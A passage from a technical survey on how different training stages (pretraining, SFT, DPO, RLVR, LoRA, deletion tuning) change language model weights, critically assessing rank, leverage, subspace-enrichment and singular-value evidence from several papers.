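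This result is about how many directions fine-tuning needs in the space of all weights, though people often cite it as evidence that weight deltas have low rank. With d = 1, the single trainable number multiplies a random pattern of changes across every weight in the model. Within each weight matrix, that pattern has full rank and a high stable rank. The experiments therefore show that training along a few directions can reach the 90% threshold even when the deltas are far from low-rank. That threshold was also fairly lenient, since both tasks are yes-or-no questions on which guessing already gets half the answers right.

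Inspired by this result, Hu and colleagues proposed a separate hypothesis, that the change to each matrix has a low "intrinsic rank". They supported it by showing that LoRA works. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, adapters of rank one or two were enough for matrices whose full rank is 12,288. Rank-8 and rank-64 adapters shared mainly their strongest directions, which suggested that most of the extra directions in the larger adapter added little. The adapters mostly amplified directions that were present but weak in the starting weights.

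All of this evidence comes from adapters whose rank Hu and colleagues capped in advance. It shows that a low-rank delta is sufficient for these tasks, but an unconstrained delta could still be quite different.

Full fine-tuning can produce high-rank updates even when a low-rank update would perform almost as well. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base on a sentence-classification task using both methods. The updates from full fine-tuning consistently had an effective rank above 400, out of a maximum of 768. A random square matrix of that width would have an effective rank of about 620. Yet a rank-1 adapter reached 86.8% accuracy on the same task, against 87.5% for full fine-tuning. Effective rank gives a lot of weight to weak directions, so most of these 400 may matter little to the model's behaviour.

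The scaling constant also affects the update's effective rank. LoRA adds (α/r)BA to the starting weights, where the user chooses α. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained adapters with r = 768, which puts no real limit on the rank. With the same loss and data, the effective rank appeared to stay above 100 when α was twice r, but stayed below 50 when α was fixed at 8.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues also looked at the tuned matrix W + ΔW as a whole and found a more specific difference between the two methods. Some of the strongest singular directions of LoRA-tuned matrices resembled nothing in the starting matrix. They named these intruder dimensions and counted them as follows:

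1. Decompose the starting matrix and the tuned matrix with the SVD.
2. Take the ten strongest output directions of the tuned matrix.
3. Compute the cosine between each of these and every output direction of the starting matrix.
4. Count a direction as an intruder if its highest cosine is below a chosen threshold.
5. Add up the counts over all matrices in the model.

In a high-dimensional space, a direction can be a mixture of thousands of starting directions without being close to any of them, even though together they span the whole space. In three dimensions, the direction (1, 1, 1) has a cosine of 0.58 with each axis, and every other direction is more closely aligned than that with at least one axis, ignoring sign. In n dimensions, the corresponding minimum is 1/√n, which is 0.016 for n = 4,096.

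Low-rank updates can produce intruders because they concentrate their norm in a few directions. Suppose the largest singular value of a large starting matrix is 4, and training adds a delta with a Frobenius norm of 5. If the delta consists of one random pair of directions, its singular value of 5 is larger than any in the starting matrix, and it becomes the new top direction. If the same norm is spread evenly over 400 directions, each has a singular value of only 0.25, and the old top directions shift only slightly.

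LoRA's update rule pushes it towards the concentrated case. If G is the gradient and η the learning rate, the first step of full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent is

ΔW = −ηG

For LoRA, starting from B = 0, it is

ΔW = −η(α/r)² G AᵀA

Multiplying by AᵀA discards everything in G outside the r random input directions in A. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest that multiplying B by A also contributes to intruders, because it exaggerates the differences between strong and weak directions. When they froze A with all its singular values equal and trained only B, the number of intruders fell sharply.

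The study covered RoBERTa-Base on six classification tasks and 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models that other groups had trained on code, mathematics or instructions. Full fine-tuning almost never produced an intruder among the top ten directions, even at lenient thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. LoRA produced them consistently up to rank 16 in RoBERTa, and up to at least rank 256 in LLaMA2-7B. A LLaMA2-7B adapter of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics had none, and its profile closely resembled that of full fine-tuning. At that rank, half of the 4,096 possible directions are available, so LoRA no longer has to concentrate its changes in a few of them.

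Settings other than rank also affect how many intruders an adapter has. With α fixed at 8, RoBERTa adapters of every rank had intruders, and higher learning rates produced more of them. Four variants of LoRA also had them. Changing the random seed made almost no difference. The training data can also make full fine-tuning and LoRA look more alike. For LLaMA2-7B trained on code, the two had similar numbers of dissimilar directions when Shuttleworth and colleagues looked beyond the top ten. They attribute this to the large shift from ordinary text to code.

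Models with more intruders tend to forget more of what they could do before fine-tuning. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and the loss on pretraining text was 0.97 across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates and lengths, and 0.59 for LLaMA2-7B. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest intruder in each matrix, with strength σ and directions u and v, and rescaled it:

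W + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

The factor λ scales the intruder direction, so 1 leaves it unchanged and 0 removes it. For a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics, setting λ to 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. For a rank-16 adapter trained on the same data, the same rescaling removed 46.5% of the forgetting but lowered accuracy by 15%. As a control, shrinking a neighbouring direction inherited from pretraining made forgetting worse.

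This is good evidence that intruders cause some forgetting in LoRA models, but they can't be the main cause of forgetting in general. On single tasks, full fine-tuning usually caused more forgetting than LoRA, even though it produced almost no intruders. But when RoBERTa learned six tasks in sequence, each task added its own intruders, and the LoRA models forgot earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model. The LoRA models with the lowest ranks forgot the most.

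Intruder dimensions are evidence about how the weights were parameterised during fine-tuning. In the RoBERTa experiments, switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA made intruder dimensions appear, even though the loss and data stayed the same. If a supervised model tuned with LoRA has them and a fully fine-tuned reinforcement learning model has none, the difference may have nothing to do with the training objective.

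### Nearly full-rank reinforcement learning updates

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, reported what looks like a clear exception to low-rank updates. They subtracted released checkpoints from before and after training and calculated the rank of each matrix's delta as a percentage of the maximum possible. The averages were 99.4% for DeepSeek Math 7B, trained with GRPO, and 99.5% for Eurus 7B, trained with PRIME, which also rewards intermediate steps. Two models trained on preferences averaged 99.8% (Tülu 8B with DPO) and 99.2% (Llama 3 8B with KTO). The researchers count all four as reinforcement learning and conclude that such training, unlike LoRA, does not stay in a low-rank subspace, even though it leaves most individual weights unchanged.

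These figures are exact ranks, so rounding alone could produce them. For example, the matrix with rows (1.4, 2.8) and (0.7, 1.4) has rank 1 because the first row is twice the second. Rounding every entry to the nearest whole number gives rows (1, 3) and (1, 1), which have rank 2.

Rounding can also raise the exact rank of a weight delta when a model is stored in bf16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Mukherjee and colleagues studied models in this format. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart. Suppose training adds a rank-one change with typical entries of 0.0005 to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of weights near 0.02. Rounding shifts each entry by up to 0.00006 in no particular pattern, so the exact rank of the stored delta jumps from 1 to roughly 4,096. The stable rank hardly changes, because the rounding errors add only about half a percent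 to the squared size of the change.

If the changes are much smaller, most of them round to zero, but the scattered non-zero entries that remain also give the delta a high rank. A dozen or so randomly placed entries per row are usually enough to make a matrix of this size full-rank, and a delta that changes only 5% of the weights has about 200 per row.

A delta whose exact rank is 99% of the maximum can therefore have almost all its strength in a few directions or be spread out evenly. This rank does show that a low-rank adapter couldn't reproduce the stored delta exactly. To find out whether reinforcement learning gives less concentrated updates than SFT, one would need the stable rank of both, ideally computed from unrounded weights, with both runs starting from the same checkpoint.

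### Training by deleting weights

A more radical exception is Deletion Tuning, from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It sets a small number of weights to zero and leaves the others at their starting values, so the delta is −w wherever a weight w was deleted and zero everywhere else.

Deletion Tuning works only on the gate projection, a feed-forward matrix in newer transformers that controls how much of each hidden unit's signal passes on. Each weight w in this matrix gets a trainable score s, initialized from a standard pruning rule that ranks weights by their size times the typical size of their input. During training, the layer uses w · σ(cs) in place of w, where σ is the logistic function. In the main GRPO runs, the constant c rises from 1,000 to 10,000, which pushes most multipliers close to 0 or 1. At the end, weights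 with positive scores stay and the rest become zero.

Lu and colleagues tested the method with GRPO, SFT and a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the model that also sees a reference answer. In each case, Deletion Tuning matched full fine-tuning on the largest models they tried:

| Training | Model and task | Before training | Full fine-tuning | Deletion Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
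| GRPO | Llama 8B, grade-school maths | 60.3% | 83.2% | 83.6% |
| GRPO | Qwen 30B, six maths benchmarks | 49.4% | 58.4% | 58.5% |
| SFT | Llama 3B, knowledge questions | 12.6% | 21.2% | 22.3% |
| On-policy distillation | Qwen 7B, tool use | 41.2% | 68.0% | 69.1% |

Smaller models did less well. Under GRPO, a 1-billion-parameter Llama reached 54.4% on the grade-school problems, compared with 60.5% with full fine-tuning. The pruning rule alone does not explain the gains, because applying it without training never raised accuracy by more than 2.4 points over the starting model.

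Lu and colleagues put the share of deleted weights below 0.05% for all three kinds of training. The figures they give for individual runs, between 0.035% and 0.046% at the end of training, are for GRPO. The distillation runs may have deleted more, since their compressed masks (the files that record which weights to delete) are four to seven times larger than the GRPO mask for a model of the same size.

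Deletion Tuning also shows the gap between exact and stable rank. On Llama 8B, it deletes roughly 115,000 entries in each gate matrix, or about 28 per column. If the deletions are reasonably scattered, the update's exact rank is close to the maximum of 4,096. Yet Lu and colleagues measured an average stable rank of only 66 to 93 for Llama 8B and Qwen 7B.

They compared it with LoRA and with a method that trains a random 1% or 0.05% of the weights. All the runs on a given model used GRPO, the same data and the same number of steps:

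| Method | Stable rank of the delta | Llama 8B accuracy | Qwen 7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, ranks 1 and 4 | 1–2 | 82.9–83.4% | 51.7–52.1% |
| Deletion Tuning | 66–93 | 83.6% | 52.3% |
| Random sparse training | 410–650 | 83.1–83.3% | 51.2–52.0% |

Full fine-tuning scored 83.2% and 51.9%. The Llama test has about 1,300 problems, so sampling error alone is around one percentage point and the methods are effectively tied. With one objective and one dataset, the stable rank varies by a factor of several hundred with no visible effect on accuracy. From a stable rank of 2 or 500, we could infer a lot about the method that produced these deltas but very little about the loss.

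Lu and colleagues find that, of the methods they compared, Deletion Tuning comes closest to full fine-tuning on a combination of stable rank, singular-value drift and the positions of the changed weights. They suggest this resemblance helps explain why deletion works, but their accuracy figures weaken that explanation, since LoRA and random sparse training did just as well with much less resemblance. The resemblance may matter more for forgetting, but the evidence there is also mixed, because Deletion Tuning kept the Llama models within one point of their original accuracy on six unrelated benchmarks, while full fine-tuning lost 1.3 to 3.1 points.

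The drift figures also complicate the claim by Zhu and colleagues that RLVR preserves the singular values of the starting weights. On Llama 8B, rank-1 LoRA changed the singular values up to 84 times as much as full fine-tuning, though both used the same GRPO loss. LoRA's learning rate was a hundred times higher, so a larger delta may explain much of the gap. Either way, a test that treated low drift as the mark of reinforcement learning could easily misclassify the LoRA run.

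## How pretraining changes differ from fine-tuning changes

Pretraining moves a model's weights much further than any later stage, but the short later stages still change its behaviour sharply. To compare weight changes of such different sizes, Shiromani uses leverage, which is the effect of a weight change on the model's predictions divided by the effect of a random change of the same size.

### Leverage

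A language model's last layer gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. Moving the weights a small fraction α of the way along a delta changes the logits by about αz, where z lists the rate at which each logit changes. The KL divergence between the new and old predictions is then approximately

KL ≈ (α²/2) Varₚ(z)

Varₚ(z) is the variance of those rates, with each token weighted by its original probability p. The formula has no linear term in α because the divergence is zero at α = 0 and never negative, so its slope there is zero. It depends on the variance because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, if two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and a step raises one logit by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1, the variance of the logit changes is 0.01 and the divergence is about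 0.005.

Shiromani averages the variance over every position in a sample text and divides by the squared relative displacement. This gives c, the effect per unit of squared distance, and leverage compares c for the delta with c for random changes:

c(ΔW) = ½ · average Varₚ(z) / (‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖)²

leverage = c(ΔW) / c(random change)

In a model with only two weights, c might be 100 for changes to the first weight and 1 for changes to the second. A random change would then have an average c of 50.5. A delta that changes only the first weight would have a leverage of 100/50.5, or 1.98, and one that changes only the second would have a leverage of 1/50.5, or 0.02. Leverage can be far higher in a model with billions of weights, because a delta can concentrate on a few very sensitive directions.

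The answer depends on the kind of random change, so Shiromani uses three:

- The isotropic baseline draws an independent Gaussian number for every weight. It is the standard baseline, and all the leverage figures below use it.
- The profile baseline also gives each weight matrix the same norm as in the real delta, which removes the effect of which matrices changed most.
- The sign-flip baseline keeps the size of every weight's change but randomises its sign, which leaves only the effect of how the changes combine.

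For deltas from post-training (the stages after pretraining), switching to the sign-flip baseline usually lowered leverage by less than half, and at most by about three quarters. The leverage therefore comes mostly from changes in different weights working together, and much less from large changes to individually sensitive weights.

### The map of released checkpoints

Shiromani measured 18 deltas from Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B, Zephyr 7B and the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The sample text was about 51,000 tokens of web pages, chat, mathematics and code.

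| Stage | Deltas | Relative displacement | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last stretches of pretraining | 2 | 0.37–0.38 | 0.78–0.95 |
| SFT | 2 | 0.15–0.16 | 5.4–5.7 |
| RLVR directly from the base model | 5 | 0.0006–0.0015 | 388–1,508 |
| RLVR after DPO | 4 | 0.0005–0.0011 | 410–665 |
| DPO | 5 | 0.0004–0.0014 | 378–22,570 |

A stage can have high leverage but a small total effect, because the total effect in the approximation above is proportional to leverage times squared displacement. For Olmo 3 Instruct, DPO had about a thousand times the leverage of SFT but moved the weights less than a hundredth as far. If random changes had the same effect at both starting checkpoints, DPO's total effect would be about a thirtieth of SFT's. This estimate is rough because the approximation is unreliable over a distance as long as the one the weights moved during SFT.

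The ranges in the table also come from few models. Both SFT deltas in the table are from Olmo 3, and other SFT deltas in Shiromani's collection are smaller, at most 0.12 and in some cases less than 0.04. The DPO deltas differ in leverage by a factor of 60, and the lowest leverage, from Zephyr, is below that of every RLVR delta, so leverage alone doesn't separate DPO from RLVR.

A delta can also look several times more consequential when the sample text resembles what the model was learning. An Olmo 3 model trained with RLVR on mathematics had a leverage of 4,356 on a short file of worked maths problems, but 235 on Wikipedia text.

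### Why long stretches of pretraining look random

A leverage near 1 is surprising for pretraining, which teaches the model most of what it knows. Shiromani measured leverage over stretches of training of different lengths, all ending at the last checkpoint of Olmo 3's main pretraining stage. Over the shortest stretch, 814 steps, leverage was 3.9 to 15 on ordinary prose and 750 on mathematics. It fell as the stretches got longer, and was between 0.6 and 1.5 on prose for stretches of about 30,000 to a million steps. The older Pythia-1.4B showed a similar decline, from 5.0 over 1,000 steps to 0.58 over 16,000.

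Shiromani explains the decline with a simplified account of training, the noisy quadratic model. Late in training, the loss around the current weights resembles a bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. Each step uses a random batch of text, so its gradient is noisy. The noise is stronger in the steep directions, but so is the pull back towards the bottom of the bowl. Over w steps with learning rate η and batch size B, the expected squared movement along a direction with curvature λ is

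(η/B)(1 − e^(−ηwλ))

Over a short stretch, the expected squared movement is roughly η²wλ/B, so the weights move most along the steep directions, which also affect predictions most. Over a long stretch, the exponential vanishes and the expected squared movement is η/B in every direction, as it is for a random change. In the two-weight example, with curvatures of 100 and 1, leverage starts at about 1.96 and falls to 1 as the stretch gets longer.

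The account gets the overall shape right but has some gaps. To match the speed of the decline, Shiromani must assume a particular distribution of curvatures, which he didn't measure. The account also predicts that distance grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps, but Olmo 3 moved somewhat more slowly than that over short stretches. It predicts a leverage of 1 on any text, yet some long stretches reached 13 or 25 on mathematics. Shiromani attributes the excess to a steady drift that the account leaves out. Pythia's values below 1 are easier to explain, because the Adam optimiser moves the weights further in flat directions than plain gradient descent does.

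Late pretraining adds more than noise. Leverage describes a tiny step along the delta, and the effect of the full delta can be quite different. For the smaller Pythia-160M, Shiromani moved the weights along the straight line between the checkpoint at step 32,000 and the final one. Moving them 30% of the way changed the predictions by 2.66 nats per token (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), but moving them all the way changed the predictions by only 0.40. Both ends of the line are working models, although the points between them may not be. A random change of the same size would be very unlikely to produce a working model.

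Shiromani measured the pretraining stretches from their final checkpoint but the later stages from their starting checkpoint. This difference probably doesn't explain why pretraining's leverage is so low, because in Pythia-1.4B, measuring from the end gave higher leverage than measuring from the start.

### Comparing stages at equal distance

The map compares stages that stop at very different distances, and leverage changes with distance. Shiromani tested this by training the same small base model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with SFT, DPO and GRPO at three learning rates each. The SFT and DPO runs used chat data for 600 steps, while the GRPO runs used grade-school maths problems for 150 steps.

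| Training | Relative displacement, first to last checkpoint | Leverage, first to last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, low rate | 0.00024 → 0.0013 | 267 → 35 |
| SFT, middle rate | 0.0014 → 0.0060 | 59 → 8.0 |
| SFT, high rate | 0.012 → 0.037 | 21 → 6.7 |
| DPO, low rate | 0.00009 → 0.0003 | 728 → 509 |
| DPO, middle rate | 0.0009 → 0.0029 | 198 → 92 |
| DPO, high rate | 0.009 → 0.030 | 65 → 25 |
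| GRPO, low rate | 0.00013 → 0.00034 | 283 → 300 |
| GRPO, middle rate | 0.0004 → 0.00095 | 249 → 294 |
| GRPO, high rate | 0.0013 → 0.0023 | 256 → 232 |

Each doubling of the distance cut leverage by roughly 50% to 62% in the SFT runs and 22% to 44% in the DPO runs. SFT's leverage was 267 at the shortest distance, not far below the released RLVR deltas, and 6.7 at the longest, close to the released SFT deltas. Distance could therefore explain most of the gap between SFT and RLVR on the map.

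The 7-billion-parameter runs support this. On the map, the released RLVR deltas have roughly a hundred times the leverage of the SFT deltas. At equal displacement, they have only 1.2 to 4.5 times the leverage of Shiromani's SFT run on Qwen2.5-7B. That gap may have other causes, since the released models differ from the Qwen run in data, base model and training settings.

In the small model, DPO had two to four times the leverage of SFT when both had moved the weights by about 0.001. Results for the 7-billion-parameter model were mixed. DPO had more leverage at a displacement of 0.003 (227 against 79), but SFT had more at 0.0005 (804 against 647). Shiromani ran each of these only once, so the reversal could be noise, or DPO's advantage could appear only after the weights have moved far enough. The released Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 DPO deltas had 3 to 73 times the leverage of the 7-billion-parameter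 runs at equal displacement. Shiromani's re-runs of one released recipe suggest that its particular loss and batch size produce much of a gap like this.

GRPO differed in that its leverage hardly changed with distance. At a displacement of about 0.002, its leverage was 232, compared with 32 for SFT. The GRPO runs were short and used different data, so the objective may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, leverage also changed little in the released RLVR stage of OLMo 2, staying between 480 and 620 at 13 checkpoints from step 200 to step 2,600.

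Even the difference between pretraining and SFT may shrink when the weights have moved the same distance. A 2,000-step stretch of Pythia-1.4B's pretraining moved the weights by 0.017 and had a leverage of 3.0. A 10,000-step SFT run on Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the weights by the same amount and had a leverage of 3.5. These are different models, and the similarity could be a coincidence, but it is a good reason not to treat a leverage of about 1 as a fixed property of pretraining.

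### Matrices that read and matrices that write

Leverage combines all the matrices in a model into one number. *The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) instead examines which directions training changes in different kinds of matrices. The method relies on the residual stream, which holds a vector for each token. Every layer adds its output to these vectors. The query and key matrices read from the stream to determine how much each token attends to the others. The attention output matrix and the last feed-forward matrix in each layer write their results back to it.

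Reading and writing matrices might change differently because of how their gradients form. Each token adds an outer product gxᵀ to a matrix's gradient, where x is the matrix's input and g is the gradient of the loss at its output. A reading matrix connects to the residual stream through x, which is the layer-normalised stream and doesn't depend on the loss, whereas a writing matrix connects to it through g, which does.

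Ruscio and Thompson compare the deltas with two sets of 50 directions. The input subspace contains the directions along which a matrix's inputs vary most, measured on Wikipedia text. The prediction subspace contains the directions with the strongest effect on the logits, taken from the final matrix that converts the stream into logits. Their score is

enrichment = (share of ‖ΔW‖² inside the subspace) / (50/d)

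where d is the width of the residual stream. A randomly oriented delta scores 1 on average.

The comparison covered 14 pairs of base and fine-tuned models, built on seven base models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. The fine-tuning methods included SFT, DPO and ORPO, another method that trains on preferences. Enrichment averaged 2.08 for the reading matrices in the input subspace (range 1.22 to 3.14), but only 1.10 for the writing matrices in the prediction subspace (range 1.03 to 1.21). The pattern is consistent but modest, since an enrichment of 2 in a model of width 4,096 means that the subspace holds only 2.4% of the delta's squared norm.

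Early pretraining gave a very different result. Ruscio and Thompson tracked the full writing matrices of Pythia-410M, rather than their deltas. Enrichment in the prediction subspace was 1.00 at step 16, rose to 2.52 at step 1,000 and fell to 1.30 by the final step, 143,000. OLMo-2-1B and another open model, Amber-7B, showed the same rise and fall. Pretraining thus seems to leave detectable structure in the writing matrices, and fine-tuning in the reading matrices. Shiromani cites the paper under an earlier title, *Where pretraining writes and alignment reads*.

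The current version reaches a different conclusion, because late pretraining looks like fine-tuning. Between steps 128,000 and 143,000 of Pythia-410M's pretraining, the reading matrices' delta had an enrichment of 3.30 in the input subspace. Ruscio and Thompson then trained the same model for 128 more steps with each of three objectives, using the same optimiser, batch size and starting checkpoint, and repeated this with three seeds.

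| Further training | Reading matrices, input subspace | Writing matrices, prediction subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token training on Wikipedia | 6.91 | 1.42 |
| SFT | 3.52 | 1.42 |
| DPO | 3.74 | 1.42 |

All three objectives produced the same general pattern, so Ruscio and Thompson attribute it to the stage of training. To find the source of the pattern in the reading matrices, they paired each token's error g with another token's input x. This left the gradient's enrichment almost unchanged, which suggests that the inputs set it and that the exact relation between inputs and errors matters little. Adam then removed about half of the enrichment. In the SFT run, it was 7.6 in the raw gradient and 3.1 in the optimiser's actual step.

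This experiment is good evidence that an enriched reading matrix doesn't reveal the training objective, but weaker evidence that objectives leave no differences at all, because the runs were short and the DPO model hardly learned the preferences, moving the right way on only 46% to 55% of held-out pairs. The high score for next-token training is also hard to interpret, because Ruscio and Thompson used Wikipedia text both to train that model and to define the input subspace.

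Released models don't show a consistent difference between SFT and DPO either. In OLMo-2-7B, the reading matrices had an enrichment of 1.71 after SFT and 2.67 for the DPO stage alone. In Tülu 3, the figures were 2.17 and 2.08. A clearer exception is E5-Mistral-7B, which its developers tuned to place related texts close together in a vector space. Its writing matrices had an enrichment of 1.71 in the prediction subspace, well above the highest value for the 14 fine-tuned models. A late objective can therefore change the writing matrices in this way, even though SFT and DPO did not.

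The pattern also doesn't show which matrices a model needs to change. Ruscio and Thompson trained LoRA adapters on one group of matrices at a time, keeping the number of trainable values the same. Adapters on the reading matrices alone achieved 83% of the loss improvement from adapters on every group. Adapters on the writing matrices alone did about as well as adapters on every group.

### Different pretraining objectives

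Language models can be pretrained by predicting the next token or, like BERT, by masked prediction, in which the model fills in missing tokens using the text on both sides. The resulting weights are hard to compare because separate pretraining runs usually end with their hidden units in different orders.

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, avoid this problem by measuring a property that doesn't depend on the order of the units. They multiply the query and key matrices together:

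M = W_q W_kᵀ

This product determines how strongly each token attends to every other token. When token j helps predict token i, training adds a multiple of xᵢxⱼᵀ to M, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the tokens' vectors. Suppose the first token's vector is (1, 0) and the second's is (0, 1). Using the first to predict the second changes only the entry in row 2, column 1. Masked prediction can also use the second to predict the first, which changes row 1, column 2. If the two changes have similar sizes, M becomes more symmetric. Next-token prediction never makes the second change, because it never uses a later token to predict an earlier one.

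Saponati and colleagues prove under simplifying conditions that masked prediction makes M more symmetric, while next-token prediction tends to give it more unusually large columns than rows. To test the first claim, they split M into two parts:

symmetric part = ½(M + Mᵀ), antisymmetric part = ½(M − Mᵀ)

The symmetry score is positive if the symmetric part has the larger norm and negative if the antisymmetric part does. A second score compares the total size of the unusually large rows with that of the unusually large columns.

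Released models matched both predictions. Models with two-sided context, including BERT and ModernBERT, had more symmetric matrices than next-token models such as GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral, which had more dominant columns. Vision and audio models showed the same difference. Saponati and colleagues also trained 12-layer models of both types from scratch on three text datasets. Both scores started at zero and diverged between the two types during training, so the difference came from training rather than the random initial weights.

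This is direct evidence that different kinds of pretraining leave different structures in the weights. But the models differed in attention as well as in objective. The masked models could attend to tokens on both sides, while the next-token models could attend only to earlier ones. The mathematical argument depends on which tokens can help predict which others, so the attention pattern may matter more than the masking.

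Other comparisons of masked prediction and next-token prediction measure performance or internal activity. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) compares the two objectives by scoring models with 210 million and 610 million parameters on several kinds of task. At the smaller size, masked prediction with 20% of tokens hidden averaged 85.1% on three text-classification tasks, compared with 82.8% for next-token prediction. This accuracy gap doesn't show how the weights differ.

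The weight changes from two training objectives would be directly comparable if both runs started from the same checkpoint. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies two pairs of models suited to this comparison, Qwen2.5-7B with Dream and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA. In each pair, developers retrained a next-token model as a masked diffusion model, which generates text by gradually filling in masked tokens. The data and training procedure changed along with the objective, so the paper attributes the differences it finds in the models' computation to the whole conversion.

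Ruscio and Thompson compared the activations of Dream with those of several next-token transformers. At the middle layer, the prediction subspace contained 15% to 16% of the residual stream's squared norm in the next-token models and 1% to 3% in Dream. The comparison did not cover the models' weights, and the models also differ in size and training data.

Some researchers study pretrained weights without a starting checkpoint. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney, for example, look at the eigenvalues of WᵀW, the squared singular values of the weight matrix W. If the entries of a large matrix are independent random numbers of similar size, these eigenvalues stay within a limited range. In many trained networks, they have a heavy tail, with a few values far larger than the rest. Martin and Mahoney fit a power law to this tail and use its exponent to measure how strongly training has shaped the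 matrix.

The method is useful for pretraining, which changes the random initial weights a lot, but much less useful for a short later stage. A DPO stage that moves a matrix by 0.001 of its norm can change its list of singular values by at most 0.1%, which would be very hard to detect in the shape of the tail.

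## The case that the objective shapes the change

Fine-tuning changes the weights far less than pretraining does, but different kinds of fine-tuning could still change them in different places. Zhu and colleagues make the boldest such claim, that SFT changes the strongest directions of the starting weights while RLVR learns through weaker ones. If they are right, comparing a delta with the starting weights would show whether SFT or RLVR produced it.

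### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference with three mechanisms they call gates. The first limits how far one training step can move the model's predictions. RLVR makes some of the model's own answers more likely, so its target stays close to the current model. Suppose a model solves a problem in 25% of its attempts, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. With β = 1 and the current model as the reference, the ideal new model multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, which raises the success rate from 25% to 48%. The KL divergence between this target and the current model is only 0.12 nats. An SFT target can be much further away. If the model gives a teacher's full solution a probability of e⁻⁵⁰, a target that always produces that solution is 50 nats away.

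A limit on the change in predictions also limits the change in weights. For a small step Δ, the divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where the Fisher information matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction in weight space. If the divergence is at most K and the sensitivity along the step is at least μ, then approximately

‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

Some algorithms, such as DAPO, have no KL penalty. Instead, they clip the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, typically at around 20% either way. Zhu and colleagues argue that this has a similar effect, but the limit applies only to single steps, and the divergence kept growing throughout their own DAPO run.

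The second gate concerns the direction of the step. A pretrained model's outputs are very sensitive to weight changes in some directions and barely sensitive in others, so if the change in outputs is limited, a step can go further in the insensitive directions. Measuring this sensitivity directly takes too much compute for models that write long solutions, so Zhu and colleagues use the principal subspace as a stand-in for the sensitive directions. They apply Wedin's bound to show that a small step can rotate this subspace only slightly.

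The third gate is bf16 rounding, which removes changes smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight's size. A weight near 0.02 must change by about 0.00006 for the change to be stored, but a weight near 0.001 must change by only about 0.000004. Rounding therefore removes many small changes to large weights, which makes RLVR deltas look sparse.

The mathematics doesn't fully support the theory. The limit on the weights holds for any step that changes the predictions only a little. That includes an SFT step at a low learning rate, because SFT doesn't jump to its target either. Wedin's bound limits rotation but not where the delta goes, and a change along the strongest direction can cause no rotation at all, as delta A showed in the earlier example. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether RLVR updates avoid the principal subspace.

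### Angles and singular values

Zhu and colleagues compared SFT and RLVR checkpoints in three settings. The first was a Qwen3-8B model that its developers had trained with SFT and then RLVR. The second was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and then trained with more than 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. In the third, other researchers had trained two versions of Qwen3-14B, one with SFT and one with reinforcement learning, until they did about equally well at maths. The third comparison is the fairest because both versions started from the same weights.

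Each time, RLVR rotated the principal subspace much less than SFT did and kept the singular values almost identical to those of the starting model.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, repeated the measurements on their own Qwen3-8B runs and added on-policy distillation. Distillation is a useful test case because it combines RLVR's on-policy text with a signal as dense as SFT's.

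| Training | Principal angles in one typical layer | Singular-value drift | Learning rate | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | above 10° | about 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 5,375 |
| On-policy distillation | about 1° | about 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 299 |
| RLVR | below 0.5° | about 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 1,023 |

Distillation fell between the other two, nearer to RLVR. But the SFT run had ten times the learning rate, at least five times as many steps, different data and a different starting checkpoint. Distillation and RLVR are easier to compare, since both started from the SFT model and used the same maths prompts and learning rate, but the distillation run used much smaller batches and moved the weights substantially further. A larger delta would probably produce larger angles and more drift, whatever the objective.

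### Which individual weights change

The case that RLVR avoids strong directions also rests on a count of individual weights. Zhu and colleagues sum the top k terms of a starting matrix's SVD and call the entries with the largest absolute values principal weights. For diag(4, 2, 1) with k = 1, only the 4 remains, so it is the principal weight. They cite tests in which disturbing such weights sharply damaged a model's reasoning.

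If RLVR changed weights at random, principal weights would make up the same share of the changed weights as of all weights. Their observed share was consistently lower. RLVR also changed the smallest weights more often than expected by chance.

Rounding could produce both results without any steering. The chance level assumes that every weight is equally likely to show a change, but a small weight is much more likely to show one. If training moves two weights of 0.02 and 0.001 by 0.00002 each, only the second changes in the stored model. Principal weights tend to be large, so a random delta of the same size would also seem to avoid them. A fairer baseline would add random noise of the same size to the starting weights and round the result to bf16.

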